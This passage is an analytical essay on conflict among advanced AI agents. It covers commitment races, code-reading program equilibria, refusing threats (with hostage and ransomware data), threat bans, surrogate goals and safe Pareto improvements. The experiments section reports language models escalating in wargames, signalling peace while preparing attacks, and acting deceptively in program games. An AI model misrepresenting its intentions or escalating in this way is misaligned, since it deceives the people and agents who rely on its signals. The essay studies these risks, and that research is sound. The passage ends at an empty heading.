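A driver can win at Chicken by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window before the other driver does. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this gives agents a dangerous incentive to commit quickly. The argument concerns agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. They will threaten others when they expect to benefit, and will usually yield to a credible threat when they expect resisting to leave them worse off. Whichever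 of them commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learnt about the other by the time it commits, not necessarily on which commits earlier in time. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment while still deciding will have to adapt to it, so thinking for longer can be a disadvantage. Agents may therefore bind themselves before they have thought carefully about which commitments are wise.

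In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each decide early on to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. When they meet years later, they discover that they define bullying differently, because they judge demands by different but respectable standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

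Two bargainers can clash if they use different standards of fairness. Suppose A and B must share 100 units of some resource, and A can use all of it while B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, their demands exceed the total by 17. If both have already committed to punishing anyone who asks for more than they consider fair, they go to war, although neither set out to exploit the other.

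Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may make commitments while they are still naive, because each benefits individually from committing sooner, even though they would benefit collectively if everyone learned more first. Even if costly threats are fairly rare among people today, Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may differ because they could bind themselves by altering their own code, and because some may be hard to retaliate against. A reputation for giving in may also matter less if there are few other powerful agents around.

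Agents who think about this race before entering it have a reason to hold back. They should expect their rivals to have committed too, and in the table above, driving on is a bad bet if the chance of that is more than 10 per cent. The danger comes mainly from agents who act first and only later realise that others were reasoning in the same way.

Kokotajlo describes the claims as "weakly held" and is not certain the problem is big. A forum essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argued that a superintelligent AI could resist the pressure by refusing to simulate its rivals until it had committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster, which would be enough to prevent the war over 17 units.

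### Whether transparency would prevent conflict

Much of this reasoning assumes that bargainers cannot inspect each other's minds, but advanced AI systems might be able to. They could give rivals copies of themselves to examine, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. This could let them prove how strong they are and guarantee that they will keep their agreements.

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that players can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In the ordinary game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But if both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program. Later work extended the idea to a wide range of games.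 If agents have full information, a shared source of randomness and the ability to make conditional commitments, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be reached in equilibrium.

For capable agents to fight a war that both would rather avoid, then, at least one condition has to fail. Apart from some unlikely special cases, Clifton argues, either they cannot or will not reveal what they know, or they cannot bind themselves, or they fail to coordinate on the same agreement. (Agents who want to hurt each other are a separate problem.)

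Bargainers might not be able to exchange information or make commitments in time to avoid conflict. An AI that spent months making itself more transparent might fall behind a rival that used that time to gain power. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they could redesign themselves or check another system's code. Even in the far future, a civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that nobody could verify it without running enormous simulations.

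Reading code is also less reliable than Tennenholtz's example suggests. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against one that differs by a single harmless character. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run their opponents' code instead of comparing it with their own. Such programs respond in the same way to opponents that behave alike, but without shared randomness they cannot achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can.

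An agent that can read another's code may also be unsure whether the other will follow it. In an example from Clifton's agenda, two robots play a game by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the other will press the button its program selects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that if both players can deviate without detection, and neither randomises, they can reach only the equilibria of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

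Agents may have good reasons to hide some information even when they could prove it. Normally, being able to prove their strength pushes agents to be open about it. The strongest reveal their strength, so silence suggests weakness, which gives the next strongest a reason to reveal theirs, and so on. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which a strong country may still prefer to stay silent. The country could prove its military strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places was its weak point.

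Suppose the rival would gain 6 from a sneak attack on the right place and lose 8 from an attack on the wrong one. If it had to guess with even odds, it would lose 1 on average, so it would not attack. If it had seen the inspectors' report, it would attack and gain 6. The country therefore refuses inspection. If the country is strong but its rival thinks that unlikely, they go to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side uses a device that reveals its secrets only if the other side's device is bound to reveal its own and to keep to the agreed settlement. The rival would then learn about the weak point only when it could not exploit it. They prove that, with such devices, every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it can be an equilibrium, including outcomes with no waste. They present the theorem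 as an upper limit on cooperation, and noted in 2023 that AI systems did not yet have the abilities it assumes.

The theorem also leaves the coordination problem unsolved. It shows that many good agreements are possible, but A and B may each commit to a different one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) observes that research on code-reading agents had mostly studied their equilibria and neglected how they might fail to reach one. Transparency can either prevent dangerous commitments or encourage them. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device before making a dangerous commitment of its own. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

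Clifton suggests that agents could agree on a backup procedure in case their commitments clash. A related proposal is to redirect threats towards something harmless. Simply making AI systems better at committing might do more harm than good, because threateners might make more threats if their threats were more credible. The transparency objection is most convincing for agents that are mature, open to inspection and in no hurry, and is much less reassuring about the period when AI systems are first becoming powerful.

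### Experiments with AI systems

Experiments can show how current AI systems behave when they can fight or bargain, although the systems have nothing real at stake. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early wargame in which five language models acted as countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. All of them escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and all were prone to arms races. Other tests found large differences between models, with Llama 3.1 8B escalating far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much more capable models have since replaced both, so the size of that difference is weak evidence about current systems.

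*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested whether language models would misrepresent their intentions in a simulated nuclear crisis, with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 acting for the opposing sides. The models signalled peaceful intentions while preparing aggressive moves, and reasoned about what their opponents believed. Fearon's theory predicts this behaviour when bluffing is advantageous. But models learn from a great deal of human writing about crises, and may partly have been imitating the Cold War leaders portrayed in it. The experiment shows that models can bluff in a crisis, but not how often they would do so if they controlled real weapons.

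The rules of a game can also push models towards fighting. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. According to their instructions, the best result is to attack while the other does nothing, and the worst is to be the one attacked. Like two gunslingers, each agent has a reason to attack first, and the victim cannot retaliate. An attack in this game could simply mean that the model understood the instructions.

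*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites research from the same year in which language models were more inclined to reach agreement than people are, which made bargaining more efficient but potentially less equal. By contrast, DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment in which an agent trained to negotiate by trial and error failed to reach agreement with people more often than one trained to imitate people. How developers train an agent may therefore matter more than how intelligent it is, although two studies of such different systems are only weak evidence for this.

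Many bargaining experiments also leave out threats, the part of bargaining that matters most for s-risks. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a buyer and a seller exchange two, four or six messages about a price, across 15 pairs of costs and values that always allow a profitable deal. The researchers vary whether each agent knows nothing about the other's position, knows only that a deal is possible, or knows both figures. This is a clean way to study private information, but agents that fail to agree both score zero, and neither can punish the other for refusing. A model could do well at this task without being any safer in a dispute that involves threats.

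Few experiments have tested what happens when agents can read each other's programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that language models in such games have behaved both cooperatively and deceptively. So transparency does not guarantee that current models will be honest.

The clearest evidence of incompatible commitments comes from simpler learning systems. In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk described tests of an algorithm called LOLA in two repeated games. These were the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious good outcome, and Bach or Stravinsky, where two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about which one. The researchers paired agents from separate training runs to mimic systems built by different developers. The agents still cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Bach or Stravinsky both often did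 worse than they would have under an agreement they could have reached, because each had learnt a different way to settle the disagreement.

These were small agents in toy games and could not negotiate in words as language models can. Still, the result shows that a training method can produce agents that cooperate well with agents like themselves and badly with others. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained agents in several ways of dividing the gains and gave them a procedure for choosing one.

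*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that AI agents faithful to their owners can still come into conflict if the owners want different things. It lists bargaining under private information, extortion and mistaken commitments among the ways this could happen. Groups of advanced agents were still rare at the time, and developers mostly tested each system on its own. The LOLA agents would have passed such a test, since they failed only when they were paired with agents from a different training run.

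## Whether refusing to give in would stop threats

Even if bargaining sometimes fails, threats might die out because a sensible agent won't threaten a target that everyone knows never gives in. Such a threat would gain nothing and leave the threatener worse off. If p is the chance that the target gives in, the threat's expected gain is pD − (1 − p)c, which becomes −c when p is zero. An agent could then protect the beings it cares about simply by becoming the kind of agent that refuses.

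Probably the most serious objection to the threat argument is that refusing to give in would stop threats. For this to work, the target must refuse when the time comes, and threateners must know this before they commit themselves. The target must also be able to tell threats from fair offers, or it will lose ordinary trade.

### Sticking to a refusal

Once someone has made a threat, the target often loses less by giving in than by refusing. In 2023, ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's computer files and demand money, hit two large casino companies within days of each other. According to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review*, one company reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of downtime. Some executives concluded that paying is cheaper.

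*To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) examines when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate with hostage-takers. According to *Terrorism and game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003), such a pledge stops hostage-taking only if four conditions hold: the government's defences are strong enough to deter attacks, every potential hostage-taker believes the pledge, hostage-takers want only what the government could concede, and everyone is sure of the payoffs. Even a sincere government may break its word if captors seize someone valuable enough, because refusing may then harm it more than the loss of reputation from giving in.

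In the 1980s, the United States broke its pledge not to make concessions to kidnappers, as Jenkins (2018) recounts in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* The Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping that Iran would persuade its allies in Lebanon to free American hostages. Captors freed some hostages while others seized more, so they still had hostages to trade. An AI system that could rewrite its own code might keep such a pledge more reliably than a government can. But an altruist without that ability will be most tempted to give in when the threatened suffering is greatest.

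Some decision theorists argue that refusing can be rational even after the threat has arrived. Under causal decision theory, the standard view, an agent compares what each act would cause from now on. If giving in would mean a loss of 10 and refusing a loss of 100, it gives in, and anyone who can foresee this has a reason to threaten it. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows whichever policy would have looked best before it learnt what situation it was in. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, an agent considers everything that depends on its way of deciding, including other agents' predictions of what it will do.

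Suppose that threateners predict their targets accurately and threaten only those who would give in. An agent that always refuses then receives no threats, so both theories imply that it should refuse, even though giving in would look better if a threat did arrive. This conclusion depends on threateners responding to the target's policy, so neither theory implies that an agent should refuse every threat.

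### When the threatener ignores the refusal

A threatener could decide to threaten everyone, including those who will refuse. Suppose again that the threatener gains 10 if a threat succeeds and loses 1 if it carries one out, and that the target loses 100 if punished. The table gives the threatener's payoff first in each pair.

| | Target gives in to threats | Target refuses all threats |
|---|---|---|
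| **Threatener picks only targets who would give in** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| **Threatener threatens everyone** | 10, −10 | −1, −100 |

The target does best to refuse if the threatener picks its targets, but to give in if the threatener threatens everyone, where giving in means losing 10 instead of 100. Both outcomes are stable because neither side could gain by changing only its own policy.

The objection assumes that the target's refusal is fixed and that the threatener will adapt to it. A threatener can make the same argument in reverse: since it will threaten everyone regardless, targets should adapt by giving in. Neither commitment has natural priority, and, as in commitment races, committing at an earlier date doesn't change that. Updateless reasoning doesn't either, since a threatener can use it too. A threatener that considers the whole situation from the outset might choose to ignore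 refusals because it expects this to make targets give in.

The threatener has much less to lose from a clash than the target. But threatening everyone never gains it more than picking targets carefully, unless doing so persuades some targets to give in who would otherwise have refused. A threatener that threatens everyone breaks even only if at least one target in eleven gives in. Refusal could therefore protect agents well if nearly everyone refuses, but badly if many still give in.

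### Telling threats from offers

Even an agent that always refuses to give in to threats has to decide which demands are threats. Suppose A controls an energy supply worth 100 to B and asks for 60 in exchange. A considers this a price, but B believes that A took the supply unjustly and ought to share it, so B considers it extortion and refuses. If A had no better use for the energy, both lose a profitable deal, and they could even go to war, like the two AGIs that defined bullying differently.

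B could avoid this by using a narrower definition of a threat, but that would give threateners a reason to disguise their demands as offers. More intelligent agents might still disagree, because the disagreement is partly about who is entitled to what. Even if two agents published their exact definitions and proved that they would follow them, they could still disagree about which demands to refuse.

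The American government says it won't make concessions to terrorists, but it exchanges prisoners with wartime enemies. It exchanged Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, having never designated the Taliban as a terrorist group. It also lets families and employers pay ransoms, and doesn't stop other governments from making concessions to free Americans. Jenkins explains the history behind these distinctions, but points out that outsiders may see them as inconsistencies. A kidnapper could reasonably expect someone to pay.

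### The price of one failure

Refusing can go badly wrong if even a few threateners take no notice. Suppose that giving in costs the target d, that an executed threat costs it h, and that a share s of threateners are stubborn: they make their threats whatever the target's policy, and carry them out if it refuses. The others leave refusers alone. A target who always gives in loses d to every threatener. One who always refuses loses h to the stubborn ones and nothing to the rest, or sh on average. Refusing is therefore the better policy when

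sh < d, or equivalently s < d/h.

If d = 10 and h = 100, refusing is better when fewer than one in ten threateners are stubborn. If a threatener could inflict 10,000 units of harm for the same demand, the limit would fall to one in 1,000. Ellsberg's critical risk has the same form, but it concerns whether a particular threatener is bluffing. To apply the limit here, the target needs to know what kinds of threatener exist, including those who are stubborn only because they never heard of its policy or didn't believe it.

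If one concession attracted nine further demands of the same size, d would be 100, and refusing would be better unless every threatener was stubborn. So the case for refusing is strongest when threats are repeated and each does limited harm, and weakest when one threatener can cause enormous suffering and the target cares about all of it. Another option is to lower h by giving agents a surrogate goal, so that threateners threaten to do something harmless instead.

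### Hostages and ransoms

Kidnapping is the closest human test of whether refusing to give in deters threats. The United States has publicly refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973, and Britain has a similar policy, while several governments in continental Europe reportedly pay. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) counts 1,185 Westerners taken hostage abroad by terrorist, militant and pirate groups since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

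These totals aren't adjusted for how many people from each country were within the kidnappers' reach. The American total could be higher than the French one despite some deterrence if far more Americans were working in dangerous places. Kidnappers also often take whoever is available, and may not learn a victim's nationality until afterwards.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, looked instead at how the rate of kidnapping changed over time in three groups of countries with different records of making concessions. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013. These estimates are better evidence about incentives than a count of victims, but they could still reflect other changes.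 For example, al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans.

An overview of hostage research by Good Authority, a political science site, describes the same split. Several think-tank reports find that refusing concessions doesn't deter kidnappers, while a small academic literature suggests that making concessions encourages more kidnapping. Both could be right, since a ransom might encourage a gang to kidnap more foreigners without leading it to target those whose governments pay.

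The refusing countries also did not refuse every time. Jenkins, citing the study by Brandt and colleagues, reports that kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 per cent of American cases and 10.4 per cent of British ones between 2001 and 2013. For ten countries known for making concessions, the figure was 23.8 per cent. The evidence therefore compares countries that gave in about one time in ten with countries that gave in about one time in four. Nobody has observed what kidnappers would do if they knew a whole country would never pay.

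Many kidnappers might not change their behaviour even then. Jenkins points out that they may not know about a policy, believe it or care about it. Of 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, remote tribal groups or lone individuals carried out 18. In another 118 the kidnappers remain unknown, and most were probably criminals who didn't mind whether a government or a family paid. Some terrorists wanted publicity, or a hostage to shield them from bombing, and could get either without a concession. Uruguay refused to bargain in the early 1970s, but kidnappings continued, many without any demand.

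Refusal can also shift threats to other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line, guerrillas turned to company executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Sandler and Arce describe a similar effect from physical protection. In their model, a business that guards itself better makes attacks on tourists more likely, so businesses spend more on security than would be best for everyone.

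When refusal doesn't deter kidnappers, the hostages suffer. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), but only 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria. It released none of the four Americans. It murdered three of them, and the fourth died in captivity. Hatred of the United States explains part of this difference, but Britain's refusal to pay probably matters too, and these numbers show how bad a policy of refusal can be for people who have already been taken hostage.

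### Ransomware

Ransomware looks like a better test, because most attackers want money and they threaten thousands of victims a year. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) covers victims who hired its subsidiary Coveware to help them respond. The share who paid fell from 36 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 19 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. When attackers had stolen data without locking it, 15 per cent of victims paid.

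Ransomware attacks do not seem to have fallen in response to more victims refusing to pay. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the blockchain research company Chainalysis found a 50 per cent rise in claimed attacks in 2025, although only 28 per cent of victims paid. The payment rate three years earlier was 78.9 per cent, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that total payments fell by only 8 per cent in 2025 because the victims who did pay tended to pay more. The median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556. If these figures are right, gangs attacked more often even though their income per claimed attack fell by nearly two fifths.

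The count of attacks may mislead, however, because gangs often publish the names or data of victims who won't pay. SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* notes that an increase in these posts could mean that more victims are refusing and gangs are carrying out more of their threats. Attacks could then appear to rise even if their true number stayed the same. Official American figures, which don't depend on these posts, were nearly flat. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury's financial crimes agency, received reports of 1,512 incidents in 2023 and 1,476 in 2024. But financial firms file these reports, so the figures probably miss many attacks in which no money moved.

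It is also unclear how common refusal has become. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48 per cent of victims with encrypted data said they had paid, close to the average for the past four years. Among state and local governments, the figure was 72 per cent. Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries. The lower rates come from Coveware's own clients, who had expert advice and whom Veeam does not consider representative.

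Even at the lowest reported payment rate, extortion can be profitable. Coveware's median payment in the second quarter of 2026 was $150,000. If 19 per cent of victims pay that much, a gang makes an average of $28,500 per victim, which would easily cover the cost of a cheap attack. A few very large ransoms raised the true average far above this. Gangs can also change their methods. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes some gangs running cheap campaigns against many medium-sized firms, with lower demands that victims are more likely to meet, and others spending more on breaking into large companies.

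The ransomware evidence is consistent with the claim that complete refusal would stop threats, but it shows that refusal can become much more common while threats remain worth making. Until that changes, more refusals may simply mean that more threats are carried out.

Many of these victims also refuse because, as Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) explains, they have learnt that paying may not buy what the gang promised. When police raided the LockBit gang in 2024, they found stolen data that the gang had promised to delete for victims who paid. This reason for refusing may not apply to future threats, because threateners might be able to prove that they would keep their promises. Forethought's essay suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad, which would help honest trade but also make it safer to pay an extortionist.

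### Banning threats

If only one target refuses to give in, threateners may just move on to others, so targets might do better to refuse together. But each would then be tempted to give in quietly when threatened, leaving the others to face a richer and more confident threatener. Laws and treaties could help by punishing those who give in or those who make threats.

Laws against paying ransoms have a poor record. Italy and Colombia both had them for a time, with little apparent effect. Such laws can lead people to negotiate in secret and make criminals of families who pay. Governments also find it hard to refuse. In January 2014 the UN Security Council warned in Resolution 2133 that ransoms paid to terrorists fund future kidnappings, according to the text quoted by People's Pundit Daily. France paid the Islamic State that same year, according to New America.

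Punishing threateners works better than refusing to give in. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary kidnappers, but such kidnappings are rare because the police usually catch the kidnappers and courts punish them severely. Jenkins concludes that what happens to kidnappers affects the number of kidnappings more than whether anyone pays them. Kidnappings in several countries declined after the authorities destroyed the groups responsible. In the formula for threats, punishment lowers the expected gain even when the target gives in, so it can deter threats that refusal alone would not.

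Enforcing a ban on threats requires an authority stronger than the threatener. A 1979 UN convention already covers hostage-taking, yet Good Authority describes a recent rise in "hostage diplomacy", in which governments such as Russia's and Iran's detain foreigners to win concessions. No police force can arrest a powerful state, and there might be none that could arrest the powerful groups in the threat argument, especially if they were spread across many star systems.

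In Forethought's essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider a legal system that would reliably prevent threats that destroy value. They find it "not obvious" that every group would accept such a system, or that it would be stable. Groups would have to agree on what counts as a threat, and enforcers might have to inspect private computers to check that nobody was creating victims there. A group that was gaining power might also support the law while weak and abandon it later.

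One reply is that most groups would gain from a ban, since threats that are carried out destroy things they care about. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves conclude that preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort and some sacrifice, because the threats would destroy a great deal of value according to most of the moral views they consider. Anthis also suggests that norms against interfering with others might prevent threats. Groups that expected to be victims about as often as threateners would have good reason to support either a ban or such norms.

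But some groups might expect to gain from threats. Suppose that, without a ban, A and B would each win 3 from threats they make and lose 5 to threats they receive. C would also win 3, but would lose nothing, because it cares about nothing that the others can easily damage. A ban would leave A and B each 2 better off and C 3 worse off. A and B could together give C 3 to accept the ban and still be 1 better off in total. But they would then be rewarding C for not threatening them, which a policy of never giving in forbids.

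If A and B were strong enough, they could impose the ban on C instead. A country's laws work this way, since the state can ban kidnapping without the consent of potential kidnappers. A majority that cared about preventing suffering could use the same power to protect beings who have no say in the bargaining. But it could also outlaw harmless things that only a minority values, a danger that Moorhouse and MacAskill raise about majority rule in general. They also warn that if only a few people hold power, the best moral views are less likely to have any influence.

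## Redirecting threats to harmless targets

Refusing or banning threats is meant to reduce how many are made, while surrogate goals are meant to prevent suffering when a threat is carried out. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that the target adopts to give threateners something harmless to threaten. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* says that Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and that Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

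### How a surrogate goal works

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and that Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice might still pay him not to make it, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she stays alive.

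Humans can't easily acquire a hatred of platinum spheres, but developers could give an AI system such a goal with much less difficulty. Baumann suggests that anger at flag-burning might be a rough human equivalent, though a debatable one. In the version researchers now mostly study, a person keeps their own values and gives the extra goal only to the AI agent that bargains for them.

Suppose a threatener demands resources worth 10 from an altruist's AI agent, and threatens to create digital minds and make them suffer if the agent refuses. The altruist counts that suffering as a loss of 100, and causing it would use up 1 unit of the threatener's resources. The altruist tells the agent to treat it as equally bad if the threatener simply destroys that unit instead. The table gives the threatener's payoff first and the altruist's second.

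| | Threat to cause suffering | Threat to burn resources |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| Agent refuses and the threatener goes ahead | −1, −100 | −1, 0 |
| Average if the agent gives in half the time | 4.5, −55 | 4.5, −5 |

A surrogate goal leaves the threatener equally well off but cuts the altruist's average loss from 55 to 5 and the worst-case loss from 100 to 10. The remaining loss is the resources the altruist hands over, which a surrogate goal doesn't prevent. Baumann says this part of the problem needs a separate solution.

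Once the threatener switches targets, the altruist has reason to want the agent to refuse every time, since burnt resources do the altruist no harm. But a threatener who expected this would go back to threatening suffering. The method therefore works only if the agent takes the harmless threat as seriously as it would have taken a threat of suffering.

Baumann calls a surrogate goal "threatener-neutral" if it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish the target for adopting it by harming what the target originally cared about. If it made them more attractive, it would encourage extortion. Neutrality is hard to maintain when circumstances change. For example, cheaper platinum mining would make it easier to threaten to create Alice's sphere. Threats to burn money avoid this difficulty, because a threatener who burns $100 is always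 $100 poorer.

The surrogate goal also must not affect the agent's behavior when nobody is making threats. Alice can ignore her sphere in ordinary life because such spheres almost never exist. An agent could instead care about the surrogate only when someone uses it in a threat, but it would then have to distinguish threats from offers, which is also a difficulty for a policy of refusing threats.

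The surrogate must also be separate from the original goal. If Alice chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate, Bob could threaten both goals with one death threat. It helps if the surrogate can scale, so that a threatener who wants to apply more pressure can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would have a reason to change its goals again. Alice now cares about spheres, so she might protect them with another surrogate, or delete the goal so that nobody could threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals. An agent that follows updateless decision theory might not need to change its goals, since it could adopt a policy of taking threats against the surrogate seriously.

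### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Bargainers often can't agree on one because they disagree about what would happen without it. If each driver in a game of Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a compromise. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes that leave no party worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. They call these safe Pareto improvements, and surrogate goals are a special case.

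In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. A representative can demand the desert or yield it, and can raise an army or not. Raising an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so both representatives will raise one. That leaves the following game, in which the countries go to war if both representatives demand the desert.

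| | B demands | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could instead tell their representatives to raise no armies, but to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. The representatives then have the same incentives as before. But if both make demands, no war follows, and each country actually receives 1. Each country gives these instructions only if the other gives matching ones, so neither can gain by secretly sending an army.

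To state this formally, let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play a game G, and let u give the original players' payoffs. A modified game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G))

for every player, with certainty. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this holds exactly when one can match the outcomes of the two games so that each outcome of G corresponds only to outcomes of G′ that every player likes at least as much. In the desert example, war corresponds to the unarmed clash, and the other outcomes correspond to ones with the same payoffs.

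To establish such a match, they assume that representatives never choose an action if another would be better whatever the other side does, and that removing such actions from the game would not change how the representatives play. They also assume that representatives play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if their actions can be paired so that each player's payoffs in one game equal a positive multiple of their payoffs in the other plus a constant (u = λu′ + c, with λ > 0).

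This change works without anyone having to estimate the chance of war. If each representative would make a demand a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the change would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The payoff would rise from −3 to 1 if they would always have fought, and stay the same if they would never have fought.

The assumption about isomorphic games is the more doubtful one. A representative who knows that the war is imaginary might bargain more boldly, even though instructed to treat it as being just as bad as a real one. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that context and labels can affect how people play, and suggest including relevant context in the description of the game. But the theory then covers fewer real disputes, because an imaginary war never has quite the same context as a real one.

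*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the theory to players who can also destroy resources or pay each other and outsiders. For example, a game of Chicken might give each driver −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Every outcome except the crash totals 6. The drivers could write their choices on slips of paper and reveal them at the same time. They would then commit to an outcome that totals 6 in the real game, and make payments so that each ends up with the payoff that the slips determine.

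If both slips read "drive on", each driver must end up with −9, which leaves 24 units over. The drivers can't keep these units, because a crash would then no longer hurt and they would play differently, so they sell an outsider the right to receive them. An outsider who expects each driver to drive on one time in six would pay up to 24 × 1/36, or two thirds of a unit, and the drivers would share this and never crash. The scheme works only if the outsider has no influence over the drivers and the drivers don't learn the price before they play.

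Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes. Allowing payments made such improvements much more common but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one, because they could argue about how to divide the gains.

### Renegotiation between programs

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the original players cannot or will not assign probabilities to what their representatives would do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, drops this assumption. Its players choose computer programs that can read each other's code. Each player picks the program that seems best given its beliefs, which may be wrong, about the other player's program.

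In their example, two people's AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first person values the three possible times at 3, 1 and 1, and the second values them at 1, 3 and 1. If the assistants can't agree, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. Each person expects the other's assistant to give way, so each tells their own to insist on the time they value most, and the meeting never happens.

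A renegotiation program makes the same demands as its owner's original program. If this leads to a wasteful outcome and the other program can also renegotiate, they look for a better outcome that both would accept. Here they could settle on the third time, which is worth 1 to each person. Neither assistant has lowered its opening demands, so each has kept its chance of getting 3.

Two such programs may still fail to agree if each will accept only one particular improvement. A more flexible program announces a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on what the other program would accept. There is a proof that, under certain assumptions, players are always willing to use programs that guarantee each player at least the payoff from that player's least favourite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, each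 person is guaranteed 1, the same as they would get by conceding completely.

The reason is that offering the other side no more than it could have had by conceding gives it no incentive to bargain harder. However, players may fail to agree on anything better than this guaranteed outcome, even after repeated renegotiation. The guarantee could still be very valuable for s-risks, because the difference between conceding and suffering an executed threat may be enormous.

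The result depends on strong assumptions. Players must be able to read each other's code exactly, choose their programs independently, and be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. They must also prefer to accept more outcomes when doing so doesn't change their expected payoff. Agents that can only partly inspect each other, or that commit at different times, might behave differently.

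### An experiment with language models

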